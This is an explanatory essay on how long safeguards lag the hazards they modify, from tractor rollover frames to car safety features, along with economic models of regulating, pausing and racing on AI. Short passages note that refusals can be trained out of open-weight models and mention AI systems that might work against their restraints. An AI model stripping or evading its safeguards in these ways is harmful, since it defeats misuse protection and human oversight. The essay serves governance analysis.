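# Safety technologies and how far they lag behind the hazards they modify

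## What a safety technology is and how its lag is measured

A safety technology modifies another technology to make it less harmful. One example is the rollover protective structure, a steel frame around a farm tractor's seat that keeps a protected space around the driver if the tractor overturns. Tractor rollovers are the leading cause of death in American agriculture. Together with a seat belt, the frame is 99 per cent effective at preventing deaths and serious injuries, according to *An exploration of rollover protective structures (ROPS) rebate program media coverage*. In the 1950s, engineers began studying how much energy such a frame must absorb, according to *Energy Absorption in Actual Tractor Rollovers with Different Tire Configurations*, and the frame has been standard on new tractors in the United States since 1985. The same study conservatively estimates that rollovers still kill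 120 people a year in the United States. *A Solution to Prevent and Minimize the Consequences of Accidents* cites an estimate that 1.6 million old tractors in the United States alone lack the frame.

A safeguard here means one particular safety technology applied to one particular hazard, such as a protective frame on a tractor or a filter around an AI model. Its lag is the time from the first working demonstration of the hazardous capability to the day when nearly every unit in use carries the safeguard. The invention lag is the part before anyone has a safeguard that works, and the adoption lag is the rest, while the safeguard spreads. The adoption lag for tractors has been hard to shorten because a tractor lasts for decades and its owner has to pay for the change.

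### Four kinds of technology

Much of the vocabulary comes from Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), who argue in *Differential technology development* that policy can make use of the order in which technologies arrive, as it has by speeding up low-emission energy to limit climate change. Their post announcing the paper defines four categories. Risk-increasing technologies harm society, either insidiously or by making a catastrophe possible. Safety technologies reduce that harm by modifying the risk-increasing technology. Defensive technologies reduce the harm without modifying the risk-increasing technology. Substitute technologies give similar benefits at less risk.

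Coal power illustrates all of them. A coal-fired power station is risk-increasing, even though its electricity is useful. Equipment that captures the station's carbon dioxide before it leaves the chimney is a safety technology, a sea wall against rising water is a defensive one, and a solar farm that replaces the station is a substitute.

The idea goes back to 2002, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Existential Risks* that a ban on a commercially valuable technology will almost never stop its development completely, but that people can still influence how fast technologies develop and perhaps in what order. He gave the name "differential technological development" to a policy of slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies.

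The name has changed several times since, and the claim has become more modest. The subtitle of *Differential technology development* (2022) originally called the idea "a responsible innovation principle". The revised version of December 2023 called it "an innovation governance consideration", and its new abstract stated that the approach could not replace broader governance of innovation. *Science and Public Policy* then published the paper as *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), which dropped Bostrom's phrase from the title but kept the four categories, as the 2023 revision had.

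Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, doubts that people can apply such labels reliably, and gives examples of technologies that well-informed people confidently classify in opposite ways. Ronald Reagan's proposed shield against long-range missiles looks defensive, but many analysts thought it would make the United States less vulnerable to retaliation and therefore more willing to strike first. A vaccine protects people, but a government can also withhold it from an enemy or develop it as part of a plan for biological war. Some scientists see geoengineering as a remedy for climate change, while Bostrom has listed a form of it among the things nobody should develop. Labels also change as people's fears change. In 2002 Bostrom put superintelligence among the technologies worth hurrying, partly because it would help people build defences against dangerous nanotechnology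 sooner. Nielsen suspects that few people would classify it that way now.

This is a serious problem for anyone funding research as defence, but less so for safety technologies. Nielsen's disputed cases are all free-standing technologies whose effects depend on who holds them and how other governments respond. His clear cases are flame-retardant building materials and aircraft safety engineering, which each improve a particular thing with a known way of going wrong. People have less to disagree about when a technology is defined by the one hazard it modifies. They can still disagree about its side effects, and Nielsen's advice to have independent people regularly re-evaluate each case applies to safeguards too.

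### What counts as modifying

The narrower category depends on the word "modify", which is hard to define precisely. Anders Sandberg, one of the five researchers, also wrote his own chapter on the subject, *Differential Technology Development*. He counts carbon capture and the code locks on nuclear weapons as safety technologies. He counts seat belts, crumple zones, safety glass and airbags as defensive technologies because they add features to the car without changing the basic car technology.

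That reason does not justify the list. Carbon capture also leaves the basic coal plant unchanged, and a lock leaves a warhead as destructive as before. A crumple zone is a part of the car's body designed to fold in a crash, so it changes the car more deeply than a chimney scrubber changes a power station. Sandberg himself repeats the security engineers' maxim that security should be built in, not bolted on, and by that standard the crumple zone has the better claim to count as a modification.

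His list would make sense if he meant to distinguish preventing an accident from protecting people during one. Carbon capture and weapon locks work before the harm starts, whereas a seat belt works only once the car is crashing. That distinction is sound, but it differs from the one between modifying a technology and leaving it alone. It would also classify some devices oddly. The tractor frame would become defensive, since it does not stop a tractor from overturning. In a new car, automatic braking would be a safety technology and the airbag a defensive one, though the manufacturer installs both in the same factory.

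A more practical test is whether the safeguard comes with each unit of the hazardous technology. Seat belts, weapon locks, tractor frames and carbon capture plants pass this test, while vaccines and sea walls don't. The test fits the published definition, because a seat belt modifies a car even if it doesn't change the basic principle of the car. It also allows safeguards to be counted, since each tractor either has a frame or lacks one. A society's defences can't be counted this way, so research on them uses other measures. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025), for instance, sets out to measure resilience to advanced AI through the underlying capacities that help a society cope with shocks.

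The line between safety technologies and substitutes is also unclear. *beyond defensive technology*, an online essay, raises the possibility of landmines that deactivate themselves after a time or biodegrade, and treats them as substitutes for ordinary mines. But a mine with a timer is surely a mine with a safeguard, and a biodegradable one could be classed either way. Similarly, Sandberg discusses vaccines that spread by themselves through wild animals on a viral carrier. He calls a version whose modifications are not heritable a "good substitute", though it sounds like the same carrier with a safety feature. The distinction matters in practice because an owner may be able to add a safeguard to something already in use. A substitute helps only once people have stopped using the old product, and neither helps with mines already in the ground.

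Some technologies have no separable safeguard. A reader commenting on *Safety regulators*, an essay about capabilities that keep other capabilities in check, gives the example of a bridge. A bridge exists to get people across a gap, so making it less likely to collapse also makes it better at its job. One can track the rate of collapses over time, but there is no separate safety device whose arrival one could date. Economists sometimes use a broader category that doesn't require a technology to modify anything. Galasso's *The rise of risk-mitigating technologies* uses the term in its title for technologies that firms might develop for customers anxious to avoid COVID-19, where the hazard was a virus.

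Safeguards for AI models fall on both sides of Sandberg's line. Training changes a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so a refusal trained into the model is a modification in the strictest sense. A classifier is a separate program that checks requests or answers and blocks the dangerous ones without changing the model's parameters. It would be defensive by Sandberg's reasoning about airbags, but a safety technology by his treatment of weapon locks. The counting test is clearer, although its result depends on how the developer releases the model. If the company runs the model on its own computers, customers use the model and the classifier together, so the classifier is part of the unit. If the company publishes an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and alter, the unit is the downloaded copy. That copy may come without the classifier, and although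 it includes the trained-in refusal, whoever holds it can try to train the refusal out.

Sandberg prefers the built-in approach for advanced AI because he expects controlling a clever system's motivations to be far more feasible than confining an unruly one. That argument is about a system that might work against its restraints. It doesn't show which safeguard is better against a person who wants to misuse an obedient system.

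The classification of seat belts hardly matters to policymakers, because a legislator who wants belts in cars will write the same rule whatever they are called. Classification matters more for AI, because it determines whose cooperation the policy needs. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi et al., 2024) distinguishes interventions that modify a capability from those that help society adapt to it, and gives three reasons why modification cannot be enough: it becomes less feasible as smaller groups become able to train advanced systems, it sometimes fails, and it hinders good uses along with bad ones. A safety technology needs everyone who makes or holds the hazard to adopt it, willingly or under compulsion, which is manageable with five manufacturers but not with fifty thousand. A defensive technology doesn't need their consent. A hospital, for example, can stock a vaccine without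 asking anyone who might release the disease. A government that expects a capability to spread should therefore try to get safeguards fitted early, while there are few makers to persuade, and should pay for defences that will still work afterwards.

Another objection is that a safeguard may move harm onto somebody else. *Thinking Out Loud*, a forum post about safety technologies, cites large sport utility vehicles, which protect their occupants but endanger people in smaller cars, and flood barriers that increase erosion on neighbours' land. Neither example is quite a safety technology in the sense used here (weight is a property of the whole vehicle, and a flood barrier modifies no hazardous technology), but a stiffer car body or a more aggressive filter can also do harm that its buyer never sees. Drivers who feel protected may also take more risks. The remedy is to count harm to everybody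 and subtract any harm the safeguard adds. Figures that cover only the owners of the protected unit will overstate how much an earlier safeguard would have helped.

### From first demonstration to near-universal use

A single figure for the lag doesn't show how long each stage took, so it helps to date five events: someone demonstrates the capability, people recognise the hazard, a safeguard works in a test, the safeguard goes on sale, and nearly every unit in use has it. The invention lag ends with the successful test.

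Recognition can come late. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev studied surfaces that do not reflect radar. Sandberg relates that military censors saw no value in the work and let him publish it, and that American engineers translated the book and used it for the stealth bomber. Sandberg thinks recognition tends to be easier when the danger follows from a defining feature of the technology, or when the technology improves in small steps or spreads slowly. For example, physicists could foresee that nuclear weapons would be more destructive than conventional ones long before anyone built one, because nuclear reactions release so much more energy than chemical ones.

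The last stage can take longer than people expect, even when a safeguard works and buyers like it. The best figures are for American cars. The table draws on the Highway Loss Data Institute's *Predicted availability of safety features on registered vehicles* (2024), which combines data on each model's equipment with national registrations.

| Feature | First model year | Share of registered vehicles in 2023 | Year predicted to reach 95% | Years from introduction |
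|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic stability control | 1995 | 80% (standard or optional) | 2034 | 39 |
| Front crash prevention (warning, braking or both) | 2000 | about 32% | 2044 | 44 |
| Front automatic emergency braking | 2006 | 28% | 2045 | 39 |
| Front automatic braking that detects pedestrians | 2011 | about 21% | 2046 | 35 |

Stability control, which helps a driver keep control of a skidding car, shows why the spread takes decades. Federal rules have required it on new light vehicles since September 2011, and by the 2017 model year every new model series had it. The institute expects another seventeen years to pass before 95 per cent of registered vehicles have it, because older cars must first be scrapped. That is taking longer, as the rate at which vehicles drop off the register has fallen slightly with each model year over the past thirty years. Slow turnover also limits how much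 a mandate on new products can speed up adoption. In an earlier bulletin, the Highway Loss Data Institute (2015) estimated that requiring such features on 2016 models would bring near-universal coverage forward by six years at most.

Ninety-five per cent is a convenient definition of "nearly every unit", but a safeguard can be fitted and not in use. In Italy, most deaths from overturning tractors happen where the frame is missing or disabled, according to *Machinery Safety and Ergonomics*. Some frames fold down, and these would be included as protection in a count of fitted frames even when folded.

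Every hazard has a minimal lag, the shortest possible given what people knew and could make, and only the time beyond that minimum can fairly be criticized or reduced by policy. The lag for stability control is about a century and a half if measured from the first motor cars of the 1880s, but for most of that time nobody had the electronics to build it.

The minimum is often above zero because a safeguard needs an existing hazard to act on. *Safety regulators* describes a typical progression with electricity. People first produce sparks by chance, then wire their houses and sometimes get electrocuted, and later have insulation and fuses that prevent most of the harm. A reader's comment on the essay adds that engineers learn which safeguards to build from the injuries of the middle period, but doubts that this works for rare and severe risks. That doubt seems right, because electricians can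 learn a good deal from a thousand house fires, while a catastrophe that happens once may leave no survivors to learn from it.

Researchers can also learn how a safeguard performs without waiting for injuries. Tractor researchers have measured energy absorption by overturning real tractors, which requires the hazard but no victim. A developer can likewise test a safeguard on a dangerous system that nobody outside the organisation can use. Some safeguards cannot even be built without the hazardous technology. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* notes that Bernardi and colleagues recommend AI-enhanced cyber defence against AI-enhanced attacks, and a defender can hardly build such a defence before capable AI exists.

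The invention lag can also be negative. *Safety regulators* says that people worked out how to control a nuclear chain reaction, through experiment and calculation, before they put chain reactions to use. Sandberg gives the example of encryption. A fully developed quantum computer would break nearly all current encryption, and the US National Security Agency, Google and others are racing to put resistant systems in place before such machines become powerful enough. Resistant encryption is strictly a defensive technology, since it doesn't change the quantum computer, but its lag is measured the same way. Any bank or ministry still using the old encryption when the machine arrives will be exposed, so the total lag can be positive even when the invention lag is negative. The "period of vulnerability" that Bostrom worried about in nanotechnology likewise ends when adequate defences are deployed,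 which may be well after somebody invents them.

### Accident and misuse

So far, lag has been measured in one direction, from the hazard to the safety technology. That is reasonable for accidents, meaning harm that nobody intended, because accidental hazards don't adapt to get around safety technologies. A fuse that stopped house fires in one decade will stop them in the next, although it may need to change if the wiring does.

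Misuse is harm that a user intended, and people who intend harm do study the safeguard to find ways around it. Sandberg's survey of attempts to control technology gives many examples. Drug makers have devised new routes to fentanyl and new compounds that the law does not yet cover, and file sharers moved to hidden networks when prosecutors pursued the open ones. He expects the same with DNA ordered online, where it will not be enough for suppliers to compare orders with a list of known pathogens. When somebody finds a way around a safeguard, the guarded units become unguarded again and the adoption stage starts over, or the invention stage if no repair exists. The units may all become unguarded on the same day, because a published method for defeating a lock works on every lock of that model, whereas tractor frames rust one at a time.

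The few units that still lack a safeguard also matter far more when the hazard is misuse, so high coverage can be a much weaker sign of success than it is for accidents. If 95 per cent of cars have a safeguard that prevents a type of crash, and the other 5 per cent are driven in much the same way, roughly 95 per cent of those crashes stop. But someone who wants a dangerous piece of DNA can look for a supplier that doesn't check its orders. If 95 per cent of suppliers do check, the reduction in harm might be anywhere from large to almost nothing, depending on how hard it is to find one that doesn't.

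### Exposure

Even a well-dated lag says nothing about how many units were in use while it lasted. Ten years' delay on a laboratory curiosity may hurt nobody, and one year's delay on a product in every home may hurt thousands. The quantity that captures this is exposure: the number of units in use without the safeguard, added up over the years of the lag. If N₁, N₂ and so on are the unguarded units in each year, and r is the number of harms per unguarded unit per year, then

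expected harm = r × (N₁ + N₂ + … + N_L)

for a lag of L years.

Suppose that a new product has 1,000 units in use in its first year, 2,000 in its second and 4,000 in its third, with one harm for every 1,000 unguarded unit-years. If a perfect safeguard reaches every unit after three years, exposure is 7,000 unit-years and 7 harms occur. If it arrives after two years, exposure is 3,000 unit-years and 3 harms occur. Cutting the lag by a third therefore cuts the harm by more than half. While the number of units keeps doubling every year, each further year of delay adds more harm than all the earlier years together.

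By the same arithmetic, a long lag can involve little exposure. If a developer demonstrates a hazardous capability and then keeps it in the laboratory for two years, until a safeguard works, the lag is at least two years but there is hardly any exposure.

Delay does less net harm when the safeguard shifts some of the harm to other people. If the safeguard spares each 1,000 users their one harm a year but inflicts 0.4 harms on bystanders, the third year of delay adds a net 2.4 harms instead of 4. Misuse adds harm even after the safeguard is in place. In the better case, all units have the safeguard from the start of the third year. If somebody then publishes a way around it that takes three months to repair, 4,000 units are unguarded again for a quarter of a year. This adds 1,000 unguarded unit-years and one more harm, a third of the harm from the original lag.

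All of this assumes that old units also get the safeguard on the day it arrives, which often doesn't happen. Suppose instead that only new units get it, and the old ones stay in use without it for another ten years.

| Safeguard arrives after | Harms before it arrives | Harms in the next ten years if nobody refits old units | Total without refitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 3 | 20 | 23 |
| 3 years | 7 | 40 | 47 |

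When owners refit nothing, most of the harm comes after the safeguard is invented. Inventing it a year later then adds 24 harms, compared with 4 when owners refit everything at once, because every unit sold in that extra year goes on doing damage for a decade. Refitting and early invention can partly substitute for each other, so the harder it is to change old units, the more it matters to have the safeguard before they are sold.

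In a growing market, coverage can rise while older units cause as much harm as before. If sales keep doubling the number of units, there will be 64,000 in the seventh year. If every unit sold after the end of the second year has the safeguard, 97 per cent of the 64,000 will have it, even if nobody has retrofitted any of the original 2,000. Those 2,000 will still cause two harms a year, the same as when coverage was zero.

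Some technologies are much easier to refit than others. A company that runs an AI model on its own computers can add a safeguard for all its customers at once. It cannot do this for copies that other people have already downloaded, so in this respect an open-weight model is more like a tractor. The yearly risk per tractor is small but persistent. If all 120 yearly deaths happened on the estimated 1.6 million American tractors without a frame, the rate would be about one death per 13,000 unguarded tractors a year. The true rate must be somewhat lower, since drivers of tractors with frames die as well. Because the risk is small and fitting a frame is costly and time-consuming, an owner can easily put it off for another season. New York State began its rebate programme for old tractors in 2006, twenty-one years after the frame became standard on new ones, with a publicity campaign and a hotline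 to help farmers find the kit that fits their machine.

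## What economic models say about the timing of hazards and safeguards

Economists study the timing of dangerous technologies with mathematical models. They make assumptions about benefits, harms and learning, then derive what a government or firm should do. Any numbers in these models are illustrations or forecasts, not measurements, but the models help show which facts a decision depends on. Some economists conclude that delay makes people safer and others that it does not. Much of the disagreement comes from whether they assume a safeguard arrives sooner while few people use the hazardous technology or once many do.

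### Waiting to learn about harm that is hard to undo

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) model an economy in which each of many sectors can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may or may not eventually cause a disaster. If it does, the disaster arrives at a constant rate, so each year without one makes people more confident that none is coming. When a disaster strikes, each sector using the new technology suffers damage in proportion to the technology's quality, because a more capable tool does more harm when people misuse it. Some of those sectors then cannot switch back. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest, for example, that schools may be unable to give up language models even after finding that the models harm learning.

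A sector should switch when

αQ_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (δ − α)Q_N/(ρ − g_N)].

The left side is the extra output from switching now. Q_N and Q_O are the qualities of the new and old technologies, and α measures how well the new one suits the sector. The right side is the expected loss, which is the product of the current belief that a disaster is coming (μ), the yearly rate at which it would arrive (λ), the chance that the sector gets stuck with the new technology (η) and the cost of being stuck. That cost is all future output from the old technology, plus the amount by which the damage (δ) exceeds the new technology's output in every later year. The discount rate is ρ, and g_O and g_N are the growth rates of the old and new technologies.

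The case for waiting depends on irreversibility. If every sector could switch back, η would be zero, so the right side would also be zero, and each sector should adopt the new technology as soon as it was better than the old one.

In one illustration, there is a 20 per cent chance that a disaster is in store, and if so it takes 20 years to arrive on average. A sector has an even chance of getting stuck, and damage ranges from one to five times its output. The old technology improves by 2 per cent a year. If the new one improves by 2.6 per cent, the best path takes about 40 years to reach every sector. If it improves by 3.8 per cent, the best path takes almost 60. With the same numbers, the condition puts first use after about 18 years for the slower technology and 9 for the faster one. Faster improvement therefore brings forward the safest uses and postpones the most harmful ones. It postpones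 them because the potential damage grows along with the technology, and because a few years' delay is a small loss compared with the value of the future.

These results rest on the strong assumptions that damage exceeds the benefits once a disaster strikes and that society learns at the same speed whether or not anyone is using the technology. The model also has no safeguards, and Acemoglu and Lensman note that faster adoption can become optimal if regulation or something else prevents misuse. In their condition, a safeguard would lower δ and a dependable way of withdrawing the technology would lower η, and either change would justify earlier use.

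Left alone, firms adopt too early, because a firm bears only part of the damage, γ, and ignores the rest. The government can correct this with a yearly tax on each sector that uses the new technology, equal to the expected damage the firm ignores:

tax = μλη(δ − γ)Q_N/(ρ − g_N).

If the damage in one sector is three times its output and the firm would bear two-thirds of it, then with the slower-growing technology the tax starts at about 36 per cent of the sector's output. It eventually falls to zero if people become reassured faster than the technology becomes more dangerous (λ > g_N).

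Setting such taxes requires detailed knowledge of the damage in every sector. A single tax for all sectors requires less information, but it produces the best outcome only if the sectors that would harm society most are also those where firms would suffer most. The paper's counterexample is disinformation on social media, which may be disastrous for democracy but profitable for the platforms. A uniform tax delays adoption in every sector without changing the order, so the platforms would still be among the first to adopt.

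One proposal for such cases is a regulatory sandbox, in which the government bars the new technology until a set date from sectors whose potential damage is above some threshold and leaves other sectors free to use it. At least one rule of this kind is provably better than no regulation, provided that the sectors are otherwise alike and firms everywhere ignore some of the damage. Combining the rule with a uniform tax generally works better than using either alone. The proof doesn't establish where the threshold should be, and a badly chosen one could be worse than no regulation.

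### Speed limits that buy time for safeguards

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, people learn only by waiting. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) adds learning by doing. A firm chooses the scale of a technology at each date and can never reduce it. A larger scale brings society greater gains if the technology is good and greater losses if it is bad. Both expanding and waiting provide information about which it is. The firm knows at least as much as the regulator and is more eager to expand, because it captures a large share of any gains or escapes part of any losses.

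Their proposed rule is an adaptive speed limit. The regulator works out the path of scales ℓ₁, ℓ₂ and so on that it would choose if it ran the technology itself, using only what it knows at each date:

maximise the expected value of V(μ, ℓ₁) + βV(μ, ℓ₂) + β²V(μ, ℓ₃) + …, where ℓ never falls.

Here V is society's expected gain in a period, μ is the current belief that the technology is good, and β discounts later periods. The regulator forbids any scale above that path and charges nothing below it. As evidence comes in, μ changes, and so does the limit.

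Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other rule offers a better worst case, whatever the firm privately knows and however reckless it is. If a firm that is keener than society to expand stops short of the limit, it must have a good reason, such as bad news or the value of waiting for more news, and society benefits from its restraint too. They also prove that, when the technology has a finite number of possible scales, this is the only rule that both provides that guarantee and gives the regulator no reason to abandon it later. The argument depends on the regulator being able to observe the scale and enforce the limit, and on the firm erring towards haste. A limit would not speed up a firm that was more timid than society.

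In a short extension that adds safeguards, the technology may turn from bad to good at a rate λ(ℓ, t), because researchers find a technical remedy or legislators write better rules. By assumption, this rate falls or stays constant as the scale ℓ grows, since harm from a larger technology is harder to mitigate. Waiting then gives people time both to learn whether the technology is dangerous and to make it less so.

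The authors give no numbers for this case, but a small example shows the trade-off. Suppose a product can run at a scale of 1 or 10 units, and nobody can shrink it once it has grown. There is a 40 per cent chance that it is dangerous. Each unit brings a net gain of 1 a year if the product is safe and a net loss of 2 if it is dangerous, so if b is the chance that it is still dangerous,

expected gain in a year = scale × (1 − 3b).

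If the product is dangerous, engineers have a 25 per cent chance each year of finding a safeguard while the product is used on a small scale, but only a 5 per cent chance once it is used on a large scale. The regulator must decide in advance how many of the next ten years to keep the scale small. The total expected gain is 3.7 if the product expands at once and 40.6 if it expands after four years, because by then the chance that it is dangerous and still has no safeguard has fallen from 40 to about 13 per cent. Waiting longer than that loses more in benefits than it gains in safety.

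| Years at small scale | Safeguard likelier at small scale (25% a year, against 5% at large scale) | Equally likely at both (25%) | Safeguard likelier at large scale (25% a year, against 5% at small scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.7 | 54.7 | 54.7 |
| 1 | 23.2 | 56.5 | 47.6 |
| 2 | 34.5 | 55.6 | 40.7 |
| 4 | 40.6 | 48.2 | 27.4 |
| 6 | 34.1 | 36.2 | 15.5 |

If scale does not affect the engineers' progress on the safeguard, the best wait is one year, and it gains very little. The safeguard will arrive regardless, so the only reason to wait is to avoid exposure in the most dangerous year.

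All these plans fix the date in advance. Suppose a test at the start of each year showed whether the product was still dangerous. The regulator could then allow the product at large scale immediately in the 60 per cent of cases where it was safe, and otherwise wait until a safeguard worked. If the yearly chance of finding a safeguard at small scale is 25 per cent, this policy gains 82, about twice as much as the best fixed wait.

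### When safety comes from use

The last column of the table reverses Koh and Sanguanmoo's assumption, which makes expanding at once the best plan. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued for something like this in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He thought that people become safer mainly by trying things, making mistakes and correcting them. A policy of "trial without error", his term for permitting only what people already know to be safe, gives them fewer mistakes to learn from and leaves in place existing hazards that the new technology might have reduced. If he is right about a particular technology, delaying its use also delays the safeguard and doesn't shorten the lag between the two.

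His argument works best when failures are frequent, small and easy to trace, and when owners can refit the units already in use. It fails when one error is too large to recover from. Even where it holds, people don't always learn more from more use. The first thousand units of a product may reveal most of its faults, and the next million may greatly increase exposure while revealing little more. This is a reason to expand in steps, as some developers do with AI models. It also fits an adaptive speed limit quite well, since the regulator in Koh and Sanguanmoo's model also learns from use.

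Wildavsky's argument is even weaker where engineers can learn from deliberate tests, as they did with tractors, because testing a hazard requires access to it but not its widespread use.

### Whether faster science favours the defenders

Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, gives a different reason to doubt that slowing down is safer. New capabilities are expensive at first, so large organisations such as governments can use them some years before small groups can. People who want to cause mass harm mostly work in small groups, because few skilled people will join them. Let the stock of capabilities grow at a rate g, let shares s and o of it be useful for defence and offence, and let large organisations have a head start of T years. Then

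defensive capabilities ÷ offensive capabilities = (s/o) × (1 + g)^T.

The ratio rises with g, because a head start of T years matters more when science moves quickly. With a twenty-year head start, the ratio is 1.49 times s/o if capabilities grow by 2 per cent a year, and 2.19 times s/o if they grow by 4 per cent. Faster growth raises the ratio even if science produces far more weapons than defences.

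AI could shrink the advantage by giving small groups some of the capabilities that only large organisations used to have. If it gives them a fraction x of the difference, the ratio becomes

s ÷ (o × [(1 − x)/(1 + g)^T + x]).

The printed formula ends in 1 instead of x, which must be a mistake. When x is one half, raising growth from 2 to 4 per cent increases the ratio only from 1.20 to 1.37 times s/o, and no rate of growth can raise it above 2 times s/o. When x is 1, faster science gives defenders no relative advantage.

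The model leaves out hostile governments, which have the resources of a large organisation. It also counts capabilities rather than harm. The number of weapons within a small group's reach also grows faster, and a defender with twice as many tools may still lack the one that stops a particular virus. Clancy himself found that the effect was probably too small to matter much. He considered reforms that would advance science by one extra year, bringing forward the time when many people can engineer dangerous viruses. To offset the added risk of extinction, the reforms would have to cut the yearly risk by about 2 per cent. He estimates that a year of science cuts ordinary mortality by 0.26 per cent.

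Another argument for speed is that science may eventually end the dangerous period, and faster science would end it sooner. Suppose a hazardous capability is ten years away and its safeguard is twenty. If all research goes twice as fast, the hazard arrives in five years and the safeguard in ten, so the invention lag falls from ten years to five. New Things Under the Sun, Clancy's newsletter on innovation research, describes Leopold Aschenbrenner's version of this argument, in which growth makes the world more dangerous but also makes people rich enough to spend heavily on safety. Such a society may do best to grow quickly through what Aschenbrenner calls the "time of perils". As evidence that science can respond quickly, Clancy notes that roughly one in every 20 to 25 papers published in 2020 concerned COVID-19, up from essentially none in 2019.

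This argument holds only if the safeguard speeds up as much as the hazard. That is plausible when both come from the same laboratories, but much less so when the safeguard depends on long trials, new laws or the scrapping of old machines, because faster research does little to speed these up. Faster research also does not shorten an adoption lag like that of stability control.

Delaying a hazardous technology is the better policy when its harm is hard to reverse, people are using the time to build safeguards, and those safeguards do not depend on wide use of the technology. Moving faster is better when defenders get new capabilities well before attackers, or when the hazard and the remedy come from the same research. If researchers can work on the safeguard separately, a government can fund that work without speeding up the hazardous technology or deciding whether science as a whole should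 go faster.

### How much a pause can achieve

A pause in AI development helps little if safety research is unproductive. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models an AI company that divides its computing power among serving customers, building more capable models and safety research. Risk comes partly from running the current model, which adds danger every month, and partly from each step to a more capable one. Slowing down without productive safety research adds months of risk from the current model and does not make the steps safer.

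His scenario caps the monthly risk of catastrophe and allows at most one year of delay. Without protection, the final model's risk would be about 57 times the permitted level, so safety research has to halve it about 5.8 times. If the company puts all its computing power into safety, one halving takes 2.9 months and all of them take at least 17.2 months. The company has 30 months, which is the 18 months that development takes at full speed plus the 12 months of permitted delay. If safety research were less than 57 per cent as productive as the scenario assumes, no policy could meet both limits.

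Gan finds that doing the safety research first and then following the original development path can work well. The company's computing power quadruples in a year, so if it starts a year late, it can follow the same path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half and use much of the rest for further safety work. At the lowest productivity for which this plan is sure to respect both limits, the chance of catastrophe is 8 per cent, against 75 per cent in the scenario at full speed, and customers lose 13 per cent of the value of five years' services. These figures come from the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan points out that nobody has measured how much risk a month of safety research removes.

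Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, finds that in many of his cases it is best to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it fully. He considers only the interests of people already alive, who will die of other causes if nothing changes, and compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition. A late pause lets researchers study the system they are worried about, and keeps exposure low if most of the danger comes from deployment. But it cannot undo harm done before the pause begins, which is Gan's reason for pausing earlier when the limit on risk is tight. The best time for a pause therefore depends on whether the danger comes from developing the technology or from deploying it.

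### The Collingridge dilemma

All these models assume that somebody can hold the technology back. In 1980 the historian of science David Collingridge gave a reason to doubt this, now known as the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life, a government could steer it easily but doesn't know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, firms, workers and customers depend on the technology and resist changes to it.

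In Acemoglu and Lensman's terms, μ becomes better known over time, but η, the chance of being unable to switch back, rises as people organise their lives around the technology. Their model keeps η constant, and letting it rise with use would strengthen their case for starting slowly.

Research can widen the lag when inventors follow market demand. New Things Under the Sun describes a model of clean energy by Acemoglu and three co-authors (2012), in which inventors prefer to improve fossil fuels because they have the larger market. Clean energy, a substitute technology, falls further behind each year, and the longer the government waits, the more it must spend to close the gap. Temporary taxes and research subsidies can reverse the process, after which clean energy keeps the market advantage without further support.

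In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, Parson replies that the dilemma is real but can often be overcome. A new technology may do harm in a familiar way. A new engine, for example, still emits gases whose effects chemists understand, so regulators can know what to limit before a disaster. They can still be slow to act, and millions of dirty cars were on the road before anyone began to clean them up. But control can catch up. Parson cites an estimate that yearly deaths from coal-fired electricity in the United States fell from 23,600 in 2004 to 13,200 in 2010 as controls tightened.

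Strong control can make up for poor knowledge. Engineers cannot calculate every way a nuclear reactor or an airliner might fail, but a few competent organisations run them, and nearly everybody accepts the need for precaution. The operators can therefore build in several layers of protection without knowing which one they will need. Funding agencies can similarly control dangerous research by withholding money while experts assess the risk. Parson admits that successes of this kind are hard to distinguish from luck.

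He finds the dilemma hardest to escape in three situations. Scientists may discover a new kind of harm in a product already in wide use, as they did with the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The harm may depend mostly on how people choose to use the technology, as with smartphones and driving. Or the technology may be so loosely defined that a rule covers the wrong things, as he thinks is the case with AI. Even within AI, a company that runs its own model has something like a reactor operator's control over it, while the publisher of an open-weight model does not.

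Parson's account classifies past cases and doesn't test a prediction, so it helps identify where control is likely to be difficult but doesn't measure how long it will take. Its main implication for the lag is that a new kind of harm is a better warning of delay than new technology is.

### Races between developers

Competition can shorten the time that developers spend on safety even when they all understand the danger. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), two states compete to deploy artificial general intelligence. The chance that the system is safe rises with τ, the time spent on safety research, at a learning rate λ. One simple formula with this property is 1 − e^(−λτ). If a developer discounts the future at a rate r, and a rival may finish first at a rate h and take the whole prize, the developer does best by spending

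τ = ln(1 + λ/(r + h)) ÷ λ

years on safety.

With a learning rate of 0.5 and a discount rate of 5 per cent, a developer without rivals would spend 4.8 years on safety research and accept a 9 per cent chance of an unsafe system. If a rival has about a 36 per cent chance of finishing in any given year (h = 0.45), the developer's best choice falls to 1.4 years, and the chance of an unsafe system rises to 50 per cent. The developer is no more reckless when it has a rival, and its research is just as productive. Both calculations treat an unsafe system as worth nothing to the developer and ignore the harm it would do to everyone else.

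*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates the pressure to race into impatience, the harm that a developer imposes on others, and the contest for the prize. Different policies address each part. For example, making developers liable for harm to others would leave the contest in place. The paper also cites two earlier models. Armstrong and colleagues (2016) showed that the value of arriving first can weaken the incentive to be safe. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2026), dividing an industry among more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources from safety towards speed.

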